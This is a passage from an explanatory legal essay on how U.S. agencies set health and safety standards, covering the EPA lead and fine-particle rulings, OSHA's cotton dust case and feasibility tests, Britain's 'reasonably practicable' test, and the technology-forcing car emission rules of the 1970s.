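Wright (1980), in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA*, rejected as "totally without merit" St. Joe's argument that EPA could not know whether a margin of safety was "adequate" without considering its cost and whether smelters could achieve it. The argument is reasonable in ordinary speech, since people do weigh the price of extra safety when they decide how much is enough. But where Congress wanted EPA to consider cost and technology, as in the Act's section on new factories, it said so in the text, and section 109 mentions only health and welfare. The Senate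 committee behind the 1970 Act had also discussed feasibility and rejected it as a factor. The committee accepted in its report that some plants might close, and wrote that existing sources "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

Wright told companies that could not comply to take their case to Congress. When EPA issued the standard, it had announced that it would study the economic effects for 18 months and might itself ask Congress to change the Clean Air Act if the health protection did not warrant those effects.

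The holding applies to the level of the standard, and practical difficulty can still affect how quickly a place has to meet it. For lead, each state had nine months to write a plan and up to three years to comply after EPA approved it, with a possible two-year extension. EPA expected its gasoline rules to bring most cities into compliance without new controls. Compliance was harder for areas around smelters and other large industrial sources.

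### Why harm need not be clear

The Lead Industries Association argued that Congress had feared the economic damage that very strict standards could cause and had therefore allowed EPA to guard only against effects that were "clearly harmful". It said it was not asking EPA to weigh costs. A buildup of protoporphyrin was "subclinical", meaning that a doctor could not see it in an examination, and the association's experts regarded it as a harmless response to lead.

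Wright could not find this restriction in the Act or its legislative history. The Senate report called for "an absence of adverse effect" on sensitive people, without the word "clearly". He also thought the margin of safety refuted the argument, because Congress had required it to cover harms that research had not yet found and effects whose medical importance doctors disputed. EPA could not guard against these if it had to wait for a medical consensus. He concluded that Congress had directed EPA "to err on the side of caution".

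EPA still needed evidence that the effect was adverse, and Wright found enough. He pointed out that "subclinical" describes how doctors detect an effect and has little to do with whether it harms the patient. The Center for Disease Control already used the same blood test, with the same cutoff of 30, to screen children for lead poisoning. The industry also had impressive experts, but Wright left the scientific disagreement to the agency, as in *Ethyl*.

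The association had a stronger objection to how EPA reached its answer. The proposal had used 15 as both the level at which harm began and the target average. The final rule raised the harmful level to 30 and switched to a different statistical method, yet arrived at the same target average of 15 and the same standard of 1.5. The association suggested that EPA had chosen the result in advance. Wright rejected the argument, partly because the association's own experts had recommended the new method in their comments.

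Both petitioners also complained that EPA had added safety margins at several steps, although the statute uses the singular "margin". They wanted EPA to find the safe level of lead in air first and then subtract a single, visible allowance. Wright let EPA build its caution into the choices of 30 and 99.5 percent. This gives the agency useful flexibility, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the final strictness comes from evidence and how much from caution.

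Later events favored EPA's caution in setting the 1978 limit of 1.5 micrograms, which the industry had challenged in court as far too strict. The agency cut the limit to a tenth of that, 0.15 micrograms, in 2008 and kept it there in 2016, according to EPA's *Timeline of Lead (Pb) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*.

### Pollutants with no known safe level

The lead calculation depends on the figure of 30. Without a level it can call safe, EPA has no target average to subtract from. For some pollutants, scientists have found no safe level.

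Suppose a pollutant kills 1,000 people a year for every microgram per cubic meter in the air, however low the concentration. A limit of 10 allows 10,000 deaths a year, a limit of 1 allows 1,000, and a limit of 0.1 allows 100. If health is the only consideration, the agency has no reason to stop until it reaches zero, and adding a margin of safety only strengthens the case for zero. But a limit of zero would shut down much of the economy, and no one believes that Congress wanted that.

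In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court read the word "requisite" in section 109 to mean sufficient, but not more than necessary. A standard can therefore be too strict as well as too lax, and EPA may set one above zero. But this reading doesn't determine how far above zero. In the example, someone still has to decide whether the public counts as protected when 100 people die each year, and no study of the pollutant can settle that.

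In *Shifting Sands*, Coglianese and Marchant (2004) accuse EPA of hiding this decision when it issued its 1997 standards for ozone and fine particles, two pollutants with no apparent safe level. They argue that science can estimate how many people will fall ill at each possible limit, but that choosing one requires a principle about which risks are acceptable. EPA defended its choices as if the science had dictated them. Coglianese and Marchant think the courts' reading of the Act allowed this and may even have forced it. In their view, EPA therefore took inconsistent positions, sometimes within a single rulemaking, and avoided having to justify them. They add that analysts expected these two standards to cost the economy more than all other air pollution rules combined.

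The two authors had written a Supreme Court brief in *Whitman* for twenty scientists and legal scholars, and Marchant had earlier represented the trucking association that challenged those standards.

Defenders of EPA's approach reply that no single measure of acceptable risk could cover every pollutant. EPA had argued in the case about lead that how cautious to be should depend on how severe the effect is, how many people it reaches and how uncertain the evidence is. On this view, a fixed number could not sensibly apply both to a change in children's blood chemistry and to deaths among the elderly. Defenders can also point out that Congress asked for the Administrator's "judgment", so the statute requires a judgment without a formula. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit upheld the 1997 standards as reasonable, though Coglianese and Marchant doubt that the ruling was correct.

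These replies explain why EPA cannot use one formula for everything, but the agency should still state what risk it accepted in each case and why. Wright's opinion already required this, saying that an agency that makes a policy judgment where the facts are insufficient "should so state". EPA came fairly close in the 1978 lead rule, where it disclosed the 99.5 percent target and admitted that the standard could not protect every child. The charge is therefore a strong complaint about EPA's explanations but a weaker argument for letting it consider cost, because the agency could name an acceptable level of risk without putting a price on it. The lack of a stopping point also does not always make limits too strict. The law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that EPA has often set less strict limits than a cost-benefit test would have produced.

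### The 2024 standard for fine particles

Fine particles, or soot, are specks no more than 2.5 micrometers across that come from power plants, vehicles, factories and wildfires. In 2020 EPA reviewed its annual limit for fine particles, 12 micrograms per cubic meter, and kept it. In 2024, under a new president and the same statute, EPA cut the limit to 9.

EPA's committee of outside science advisers had agreed unanimously that a limit of 12 was inadequate. A majority favored a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favored 10 to 11, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026). EPA estimated that its tighter limit of 9 would prevent 4,500 premature deaths and more than 800,000 cases of asthma symptoms (AP, 2026). These estimates support choosing 9 over 12, but they are not a reason to choose 9 over 8, which the majority also considered acceptable and which would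 presumably have prevented more deaths. The scientific review narrowed the options considerably, but EPA still had to choose among them on other grounds.

Twenty-five states and business groups challenged the rule. In 2025, after the case had been briefed and argued, the Trump administration's EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the agency's own rule. It argued in part that EPA had acted unreasonably in 2024 by ignoring costs, which is close to the argument EPA had defeated in *Lead Industries*. According to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, a win for EPA would have let it drop the limit without a new rulemaking.

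On June 26, 2026, a unanimous panel upheld the limit of 9. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that EPA's arguments "lack merit". According to the blog post *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock*, the panel also rejected claims that EPA should have considered whether areas could meet a tighter limit, and that a statute excluding cost and feasibility would give EPA unconstitutionally broad discretion. The post describes Ginsburg as a libertarian and no friend of regulation.

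In August, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (Lotshaw, 2026, *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*). In a brief supporting them, Shapiro and Burrus (*Amicus Brief*) argue that many parts of the country cannot meet the limit, because wildfires produce 44 percent of the pollution nationwide and dust from roads and farms accounts for most of it in some places. This is a harder problem than the one St. Joe raised in 1980, because the 1970 Congress was prepared to close smelters, but states have no similar way to stop wildfires. The Act helps somewhat by letting states ask EPA to disregard readings from exceptional events such as fires.

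The lower limit has had little practical effect. EPA must designate which areas violate it before states begin planning new controls, and EPA missed the February 7, 2026 deadline for doing so. *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* (Jones, 2026) reports that in July a federal judge in California ordered EPA to finish by February 6, 2027. EPA is appealing that order, as *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported in September.

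## Protecting people as far as feasible: OSHA and the cotton dust ruling

When a pollutant has no safe level, a health-based mandate gives the agency no reason to set a limit above zero. Section 6(b)(5) of the OSH Act also aims to protect health, but it requires OSHA to protect workers from "material impairment" of health only "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court decided what "feasible" meant in a 1981 case about dust in cotton mills.

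### Brown lung and the three limits

Processing raw cotton fills a mill with fine particles of fiber, plant matter, bacteria and soil. Workers who breathe them can develop byssinosis, called "brown lung" in its severe form. In the first years, symptoms appear on Mondays, after a weekend away from the dust, but later they appear on other days too and eventually become constant. Doctors grade the disease from ½, a slight and possibly reversible effect on breathing, to 3, which is irreversible and can contribute to death from heart failure. Brennan (1981), in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, cited an estimate that at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in 12, had the most disabling form.

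English doctors had described the disease in the 1820s, but Americans did not recognize it as a distinct hazard of cotton mills until the early 1960s. The first federal limit, set in 1968, was 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic meter of air and applied only to government contractors. OSHA adopted the same limit for all employers after Congress passed the OSH Act.

In June 1978, after 14 days of hearings and with a record of about 105,000 pages, OSHA replaced the existing limit with three limits that counted only the finer particles workers can inhale. The limits were 200 micrograms for making yarn, 750 for weaving and for slashing (coating the yarn so that it survives the loom), and 500 for everything else. OSHA had originally proposed 200 throughout the industry, but it allowed weavers almost four times as much dust as spinners, partly because it concluded that dust controls in weaving might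 not be feasible "even with massive expenditures by the industry".

The main dispute was over the dust limit for yarn manufacturing. OSHA had a study showing that the share of workers with byssinosis rose linearly with the amount of dust. The figure for the unions' proposal comes from the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981).

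| Limit for yarn (micrograms) | Who wanted it | Workers with at least grade ½ | OSHA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Industry | 25% | Too weak, because mills could do better |
| 200 | OSHA | 13% | Adopted |
| 100 | Unions | 7% | Beyond the industry's "technological capabilities" |

The industry's offer of a 500-microgram limit would have changed little in several of the dustiest steps. There, 500 micrograms under the new method of measurement was roughly the same as the existing limit of 1,000 under the old one.

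Between 126,000 and 200,000 people worked in yarn production. If the percentages held for all of them, a limit of 200 instead of 500 would spare about 15,000 to 24,000 workers from the disease, and a limit of 100 would have spared another 7,500 to 12,000. OSHA did not choose 100 because it thought mills could not get the dust that low. It did not claim that the further cases were unimportant or too expensive to prevent.

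The industry also argued that grade ½ was too mild and reversible to be a "material impairment". The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that OSHA could protect workers from the early stage in order to prevent the irreversible one.

### Why the Court refused to require a cost-benefit test

The textile companies wanted OSHA to show that the costs of the standard bore a reasonable relationship to its benefits. Unlike in the benzene case, OSHA had solid evidence of a significant risk, so the Court had to decide the question. It ruled for OSHA, five to three. Justice William Brennan wrote the majority opinion, joined by the other three benzene dissenters and Justice Stevens. Justice Lewis Powell, the only justice who had endorsed the industry's view in the benzene case, took no part.

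Brennan started with the dictionary, where "feasible" means "capable of being done". OSHA therefore had to protect workers' health as far as was achievable. On this reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the Act, and had placed health above every consideration except those that make protection impossible. If OSHA weighed them again and reached a different balance, it would be overruling Congress.

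He then looked at how Congress had worded laws when it did want a cost-benefit test. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allows federal projects if the benefits "are in excess of the estimated costs". A 1978 law on offshore drilling requires the safest technology that is "economically feasible", except where the added benefits clearly do not justify the added costs. The drilling law is the stronger example because Congress would not have needed that exception if "feasible" already included a comparison of costs and benefits.

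The history of the bill supported the same conclusion. The House committee's version did not mention feasibility, and Senator Jacob Javits added it because he worried that such wording might require absolute safety. Senator Dominick, who feared that the bill could "close every business in this nation", helped write the final text. Neither senator's concern required comparing costs with benefits. Other senators accepted that the Act would be expensive, and Ralph Yarborough told his colleagues that the country should pay higher consumer prices to protect its workers.

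The industry's other argument relied on the words "reasonably necessary or appropriate" in section 3(8). Brennan conceded that this phrase, read alone, might call for some balancing, but he refused to let a general definition override the specific instruction to regulate "to the extent feasible." If a cost-benefit test pointed to a limit of 1,000 micrograms and a feasibility test to 500, applying both would force OSHA to choose 1,000, and the feasibility instruction would have no effect.

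OSHA lost on one point. Its rule required employers to transfer workers who could not wear respirators to less dusty jobs, where available, without cutting their pay. OSHA had defended the pay guarantee as a way to limit economic harm to those workers, but the Court sent the guarantee back to the agency because a requirement under the Act must serve health or safety. The government's lawyers argued that workers would hide their symptoms if a transfer meant lower wages. That might well have been a good enough reason, but OSHA had not given it when it issued the rule.

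### What the ruling left open

The decision covers standards for toxic materials and harmful physical agents. OSHA's standards for safety hazards, such as falls or unguarded machines, rest on section 3(8) without the feasibility clause. Brennan left open whether OSHA must balance costs and benefits when it sets those standards.

He also suggested that section 3(8) might limit health standards in other ways. If one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might be allowed to require only one, even if the industry could afford five. This cost-effectiveness test rules out spending that adds no protection, and OSHA can apply it without putting a price on health.

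The companies had warned that OSHA could waste limited resources by reducing one hazard as far as possible while neglecting others. Brennan replied that this was an argument about which hazards OSHA should address first. Other parts of the Act might let OSHA consider costs and benefits when setting those priorities.

It was less clear whether OSHA could choose a cost-benefit test for a toxic material. Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, read the opinion as permitting one, because the majority had said only that the Act did not require it. But Brennan had also called any standard that struck a different balance "inconsistent with the command" of section 6(b)(5). The Reagan administration favored cost-benefit analysis, and after the oral argument its Secretary of Labor had asked the Court to return the cotton dust rule for reconsideration, but the Court declined. After the ruling, according to the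 Environmental Law Reporter, the Labor Department's chief lawyer advised that cost-benefit analysis was illegal under section 6(b)(5). The D.C. Circuit took the same view in a 1988 decision that Driesen (2005) cites in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, a defense of feasibility mandates.

### The two dissents

Justice Potter Stewart did not decide the cost-benefit question. He thought OSHA could not know whether the standard was affordable without a decent estimate of its cost, and he found none in the record.

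OSHA had two estimates of the cost of equipment for textile mills. The Research Triangle Institute, its own contractor, put the cost at $1.1 billion. OSHA rejected that figure as too high, partly because the institute had counted controls on machines that processed only synthetic fiber and so produced no cotton dust. Two industry engineers put the cost at $543 million, but for a looser standard that allowed 500 micrograms in some stages of yarn production. OSHA reasoned that the engineers had overestimated the cost of the looser standard, so it could use their figure for the stricter one. Stewart called this reasoning "unsupported speculation". With other items added, OSHA's total came to $656.5 million.

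His criticism of the arithmetic is fair. Two errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, and OSHA never showed that these did. But a feasibility mandate does not require an exact figure. The Research Triangle Institute had also studied what would happen if the industry had to spend $2.7 billion to meet a limit of 200 in every operation. It expected some firms to struggle, especially small ones that would find it hard to borrow, but found no serious threat to the industry as a whole. The true cost could therefore have been four times OSHA's estimate without changing the conclusion. Under a cost-benefit mandate, an error of that size could easily have changed the outcome.

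Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, repeated his argument from the benzene case that Congress had unconstitutionally handed a basic policy choice to OSHA. Congress could have required, forbidden or allowed a cost-benefit test, but in his view it could not agree on any of these and used "to the extent feasible" to hide the disagreement. He called the phrase a "legislative mirage" in which each member saw what he wanted. He also asked why "feasible" should cover technology and economics but not political feasibility, for example.

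Rehnquist was right that a dictionary definition cannot settle how much economic damage makes a standard infeasible. A mill can always install another fan, even if the expense bankrupts it. In practice, though, the statute's wording gave OSHA a reason to reject both the industry's proposed limit of 500 and the unions' proposed limit of 100.

### How OSHA proves that a standard is feasible

The D.C. Circuit had already worked out a test for feasibility in August 1980, in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, a challenge to OSHA's limit of 50 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of workplace air. The court divided feasibility into two parts.

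To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must establish a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations. OSHA may rely on equipment that only the most advanced plants use, or on designs that engineers could plausibly perfect before the deadline. The court did not require OSHA to wait for scientific certainty.

For economic feasibility, OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the cost and show that it probably will not threaten "the existence or competitive structure of an industry". The test applies to the industry as a whole, so a standard can be feasible even if it bankrupts a company that has neglected its workers' safety for years and cannot afford to catch up. But a standard that lets a few large firms take over a competitive market can fail the test, even if the industry survives. More time to comply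 can make an unaffordable standard affordable.

Earlier standards, including the one for cotton dust, required employers to use ventilation and similar controls only as far as these were feasible. The court noticed that this could make the feasibility test circular, because a rule that requires nothing infeasible could never fail it. The court responded by dividing the burden of proof between two stages. When OSHA issues a standard, it must prove that the standard is feasible in general. After that, the law presumes feasibility, and an employer who cannot comply must prove it. The employer can ask for a temporary exemption of up to three years, raise infeasibility as a defense if OSHA cites it for a violation, or petition for a new rule. Workers wear respirators wherever other controls fall short.

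OSHA must show that a limit is feasible for each industry separately. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980), the court upheld the lead limit for smelters and battery makers. It sent the limit back to OSHA for pigment makers, because the agency had cited no evidence that the controls would work there, and for shipbuilders and car makers, because the agency had not shown that they could install controls within a year.

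The Supreme Court took a similar approach to economic feasibility in the cotton dust case, accepting OSHA's finding that the industry would stay profitable and competitive in the long run. It did not decide whether a standard that threatened long-term profits could ever count as feasible.

Since then, OSHA has developed two numerical screens, which it used in its 2016 silica dust standard and others. It estimates the yearly compliance cost for an average firm in each affected industry and compares it with the firm's revenue and profit. If the cost is below about 1 percent of revenue and 10 percent of profit, OSHA presumes the standard is affordable. If the cost exceeds either figure, OSHA looks more closely at the industry, for example at whether firms can raise prices.

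Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million, profit of $500,000 and compliance costs of $80,000 a year. Those costs are 0.8 percent of revenue, which passes the revenue screen, but 16 percent of profit, which fails the profit screen. The profit screen is stricter for any firm whose profit is less than 10 percent of its revenue.

A standard can fail a screen and still be feasible. The Research Triangle Institute had estimated that yarn makers would need to spend 1.9 cents a year per dollar of sales to meet the 200-microgram limit. That is nearly twice the revenue screen's threshold, yet the institute expected the industry to cope because mills could raise prices without losing many customers, with yarn consumption falling by only 1.68 percent.

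### What the standard cost and what it achieved

In *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened. OSHA had predicted that the cotton dust standard would cost textile makers $280.3 million a year, including the yearly share of their capital costs. They actually spent about $83 million a year, less than a third of the forecast.

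OSHA had based its forecast mainly on adding hoods, ducts and filters to old machines. Many mills replaced or rebuilt the machines instead, because foreign competitors were forcing them to modernize. The new equipment ran faster, needed fewer workers and gave off less dust. OSHA had foreseen some of this in its analysis but left it out of the cost figures.

The health results were also better than OSHA had predicted. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the share of textile workers with crippling respiratory disease fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent. OSHA had expected 13 percent of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis even under the new limit. These figures may not cover the same workers or the same grades of disease, but the improvement was clearly large. Foreign competition was partly responsible, since it would eventually have led many mills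 to buy cleaner machines without the rule. This modernization also explains much of the low cost.

The office judged that the evidence after 1978 largely confirmed OSHA's decisions on both yarn and weaving, and that a better forecast of how mills would respond would probably not have changed the standard much. It disagreed with the conclusion the unions might draw, that 100 micrograms had been feasible after all.

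The lead standard shows that low spending doesn't prove a rule was cheap to meet. In the early 1980s, OSHA estimated that lead recycling plants would have to invest about $150 million, in 1992 dollars, to meet the 50-microgram limit. By early 1994 they had invested no more than $20 million, but most still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. They had relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities instead of rebuilding. The one American smelter that used the new process OSHA had counted on went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

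The price of lead also fell sharply after 1979, which OSHA had not predicted, and many small smelters closed. The office thought many more would have closed if firms had spent what OSHA expected. The D.C. Circuit had upheld OSHA's finding that the limit was feasible for these plants, so a feasibility finding can be upheld in court and still prove wrong for a decade or more.

### Should an industry's survival decide how safe its workers are?

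The best-known attack on feasibility mandates is *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), by University of Chicago law professors Masur and Posner. They examine one OSHA rule and one EPA rule, and conclude that feasibility analysis produces limits that are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax, and that it has no moral justification. In a blog post of the same title, Posner adds that agencies measure economic disruption by lost profits, bankruptcies or plant closures.

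Two hypothetical industries show how a feasibility mandate can require too much or too little. In a rich industry, a control would save one life a year and cost $200 million a year, which firms could easily afford. In a poor industry, a control would save 20 lives a year, but it would put most firms out of business, at a total cost to society of $100 million a year, including lost wages. Under a feasibility mandate, the agency requires the first control and not the second. With a value of a statistical life of $12 million, as in the vapor example, a cost-benefit test would reverse both decisions, because the first control's benefits would be worth $12 million a year and the second's $240 million.

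David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, had set out the main defense five years earlier. Driesen argues that who bears a cost matters as well as how large it is. Pollution severely harms a few people who did nothing to deserve it, while the cost of controls is usually spread over many customers and shareholders, and a cost spread that thinly can't justify letting someone die. Mass closures are the exception because they also seriously harm particular people, who lose their livelihoods. Under the feasibility principle, an agency must therefore be strict up to the point where controls would cause mass closures. Driesen adds that the elected Congress has then made the basic choice about who pays.

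Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, responds to Masur and Posner by arguing that once people's basic needs are met, consuming a little more or less has little effect on their well-being. If the $200 million in the rich industry means that each of 100 million customers pays $2 more a year, he would say that almost no one is worse off in a way that matters, while one person's life is saved. He also argues that many of the practical faults Masur and Posner find in feasibility analysis would affect cost-benefit analysis too. For example, both depend on cost forecasts like the one OSHA got wrong for cotton dust.

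His reply answers the charge that the standard is too strict better than the charge that it is too lax. In the poor industry, 20 people die each year so that others can keep their jobs. Unemployment is a serious harm, but most people who lose a job can recover from it. The government could also support them or help them find other work, which may be much cheaper than leaving the hazard in place. Driesen's own concern for people who suffer concentrated harm seems to be a reason to protect the 20 who would die.

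Even in the rich industry, his point about consumption does not answer the objection that the $200 million might save more than one life if it were spent on another hazard. This was the textile companies' complaint about wasted resources. It compares lives with lives, so it does not depend on what a dollar is worth to a consumer. The best answer is that OSHA has no power to move the money. If it drops the rule, the firms and their customers keep the $200 million, and no other worker is safer as a result.

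The disagreement about fairness is also narrower than it seems. Driesen notes that Posner and another law professor, Matthew Adler, had suggested adjusting cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to dollars that poor people gain or lose. Such an analysis would count a laid-off mill worker's lost wages more heavily than a small increase in the price of shirts. It could account for much of what Driesen cares about without letting an industry's finances decide the matter. But the agency would have to choose the weights, and Driesen wants Congress to make such choices.

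### Britain's "reasonably practicable" test

British law uses a test that falls between feasibility and cost-benefit. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase takes its usual meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, in which Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

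The employer must take a measure unless its cost, *C*, is greater than *k* × *B*, where *B* is the value of the harm it prevents and *k* is larger than 1. An ordinary cost-benefit test sets *k* at 1. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, has never fixed a single value for *k*, but it expects a larger one where the risk is higher.

In the vapor example, moving from level 1 to level 2 costs 1.5 times the value placed on the deaths it prevents. That ratio rises to about 6 for the next step and about 29 for the last. With *k* at 3, employers would have to reach level 2, one level stricter than a cost-benefit test would require. With *k* at 10, they would have to reach level 3, the same level a feasibility test would require.

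The British test produces these results whether or not the industry can survive the cost. The Health and Safety Executive does not accept an employer's inability to pay as a reason to leave out a precaution. With *k* at 10, the poor industry would have to install the control that saves 20 lives. The rich industry could refuse to spend $200 million to save one life, because the cost is almost 17 times the benefit.

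## Requiring the best available controls, or controls that do not yet exist

An agency can set a technology-based standard by surveying what good plants already achieve. A technology-forcing requirement sets a standard that present technology cannot meet and gives industry a deadline to develop the means, so it depends on a prediction about what engineers will manage to build. People often confuse the two because both concern equipment. In the invented vapor case, the technology-based standard was level 2. A technology-forcing requirement might give the industry six years to cut deaths to the number at level 4 without closing, though nobody yet knows how.

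### Copying the best performers

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, as Congress rewrote it in 1990, covers nearly 200 hazardous air pollutants. EPA groups similar sources, such as cement kilns, and averages the emissions of the best-performing 12 percent in each group. In a group of 50 plants, that is six plants. If they emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per ton of product, the average is 4 grams. This average is the floor, the weakest limit EPA may set for existing plants, and EPA cannot loosen it because of cost. For groups of fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant.

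EPA then decides whether to go beyond the floor. It must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable after taking account of cost, energy use and side effects. If a better filter could cut emissions to 2 grams, EPA would weigh the filter's price against the extra pollution it removes.

Two of the six plants in the example emit more than 4 grams, so even some of the best performers would have to improve. In practice, EPA adds an allowance for ordinary variation, because a plant has to comply even when its emissions are higher than usual. EPA calculates the floor only from plants whose emissions it knows, so the choice of which plants to test can change the result.

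The Clean Water Act has several levels of technology-based standard, and EPA treats cost differently at each.

| Level | Where it applies | How EPA treats cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best practicable technology | Existing plants, as a first step due by 1977 | Compares total cost with the pollution removed |
| Best conventional technology | Ordinary pollutants from existing plants, such as suspended solids | Asks whether the cost is reasonable for the pollution removed, and compares it with what public sewage works pay |
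| Best available technology | Toxic and other pollutants from existing plants | Considers cost but need not compare it with benefits |
| New source standards | New plants | Considers cost, with results close to best available technology |

Even at the first level, EPA compares dollars with pounds of pollutant and does not have to estimate how many people the pollutant harms. For most of the paper industry, this level meant biological treatment, in which microbes break down the waste (Luken and Clark 1990, *How Efficient Are EPA's Regulations?*).

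### Leaving the estimate of harm until later

Congress chose technology-based limits for water pollution after a health-based approach had failed. A 1965 law told states to decide how much pollution a river could carry and still be safe for drinking, fishing or boating. *The Risk in Technology-Based Standards* (McCubbin 2006) explains that few states did so, and that regulators could act against a plant only after showing that it had caused a violation. This was very hard to show when several factories shared a river. A Senate report found "an almost total lack of enforcement". With a technology-based limit, an inspector only needs to measure what comes out of the plant's pipe.

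Congress made the same change for hazardous air pollutants in 1990, after EPA had set very few health-based limits for them. The Center for Progressive Reform attributes the change to the difficulty of linking a particular emission to an illness or finding a safe level of exposure, especially for carcinogens.

EPA said in 1993 that estimates of risk to nearby communities "simply do not play a role" in these standards. McCubbin, who examined more than 100 regulations, disputes this. She argues that EPA cannot judge whether a control is worth its price without knowing roughly what it prevents, and that the agency has often used toxicity data without telling the public. EPA's claim holds for the floor, since the agency can average six plants' emissions without knowing whether 4 grams hurts people. But McCubbin's argument is convincing when EPA decides whether to go beyond the floor. If two filters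 cost the same and remove the same weight of different pollutants, it would be strange to ignore that one pollutant is a thousand times more poisonous.

Under the 1990 Act, EPA sets a technology-based standard before it fully estimates the harm. Within eight years, it must review the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after plants install the required controls. It must tighten the standard if that is necessary to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For a carcinogen, EPA must issue a further standard if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

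That further standard does not have to bring the risk below one in a million. EPA generally treats a lifetime risk of about one in 10,000 as the most it will accept, and considers cost when deciding how far below that to set the limit. The D.C. Circuit upheld this approach in 2008. If the 4-gram limit left one neighbor with a risk of one in 20,000, EPA would have to reconsider the limit but could decide that a stricter one was not worth the cost. EPA must also check at least every eight years whether the available controls have improved.

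### A 90 percent cut in car emissions

In the 1960s, federal car emission standards followed existing technology. The official in charge of them testified in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation "gave it a good pull". In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls.

In December 1970, Congress wrote a specific emissions cut into the Clean Air Act itself. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the law allowed for 1970 models. EPA translated this into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Lee Iacocca, a Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso,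 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system whose coating turns pollutants into less harmful gases. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) reports that carmakers' own researchers had identified it as the best approach in 1957. In March 1964, the companies told California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. That June, the state certified four devices as practical, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. Two months later, the carmakers announced that they could install controls on 1966 models, using engine adjustments and air pumps of their own. Congress therefore had some reason to doubt the industry's account of what was possible.

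The Act let EPA suspend the 1975 standards for one year if the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them, effective technology was unavailable, a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise, and the delay was essential to the public interest or public health. Five companies applied in early 1972. EPA had results from 500 test cars. Only one met the standards, and none had run the full 50,000 miles. EPA still refused the suspension because it predicted the companies could comply in time.

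### The fight over the suspension

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the refusal in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected the carmakers' argument that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. EPA could consider progress that engineers would probably make before production began, but it had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

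EPA had predicted each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by measuring or estimating them at 4,000 miles and multiplying by a deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons it used an average factor of 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with EPA's factor, at 0.24, but fail with the Academy's, at 0.75. EPA never explained why emissions would not get worse. For General Motors, it had calculated how cars without converters would perform with another company's device.

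The court also compared the harm each possible mistake could do. An EPA official had argued for refusing the suspension because the agency could relax the standards later if they proved impossible to meet, but probably could not undo an unnecessary suspension. Leventhal thought a wrong refusal would be worse. It could disrupt an industry that supported one in seven American jobs, while a year's delay would add little pollution because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Relaxing the standards late would also hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet them. Ford was ahead on converters, and the cleaner cars were expected to drive less well, so Ford could end up selling cars that drove worse than the dirtier ones General Motors sold under the relaxed standard.

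Leventhal called the suspension a "safety valve" that let Congress be firm about the final standard. The court sent the decision back to EPA rather than ordering a suspension itself, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

In April 1973, EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay and set interim standards (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973).

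| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal standard | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim standard, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim standard, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 standard | 0.41 | 3.4 |

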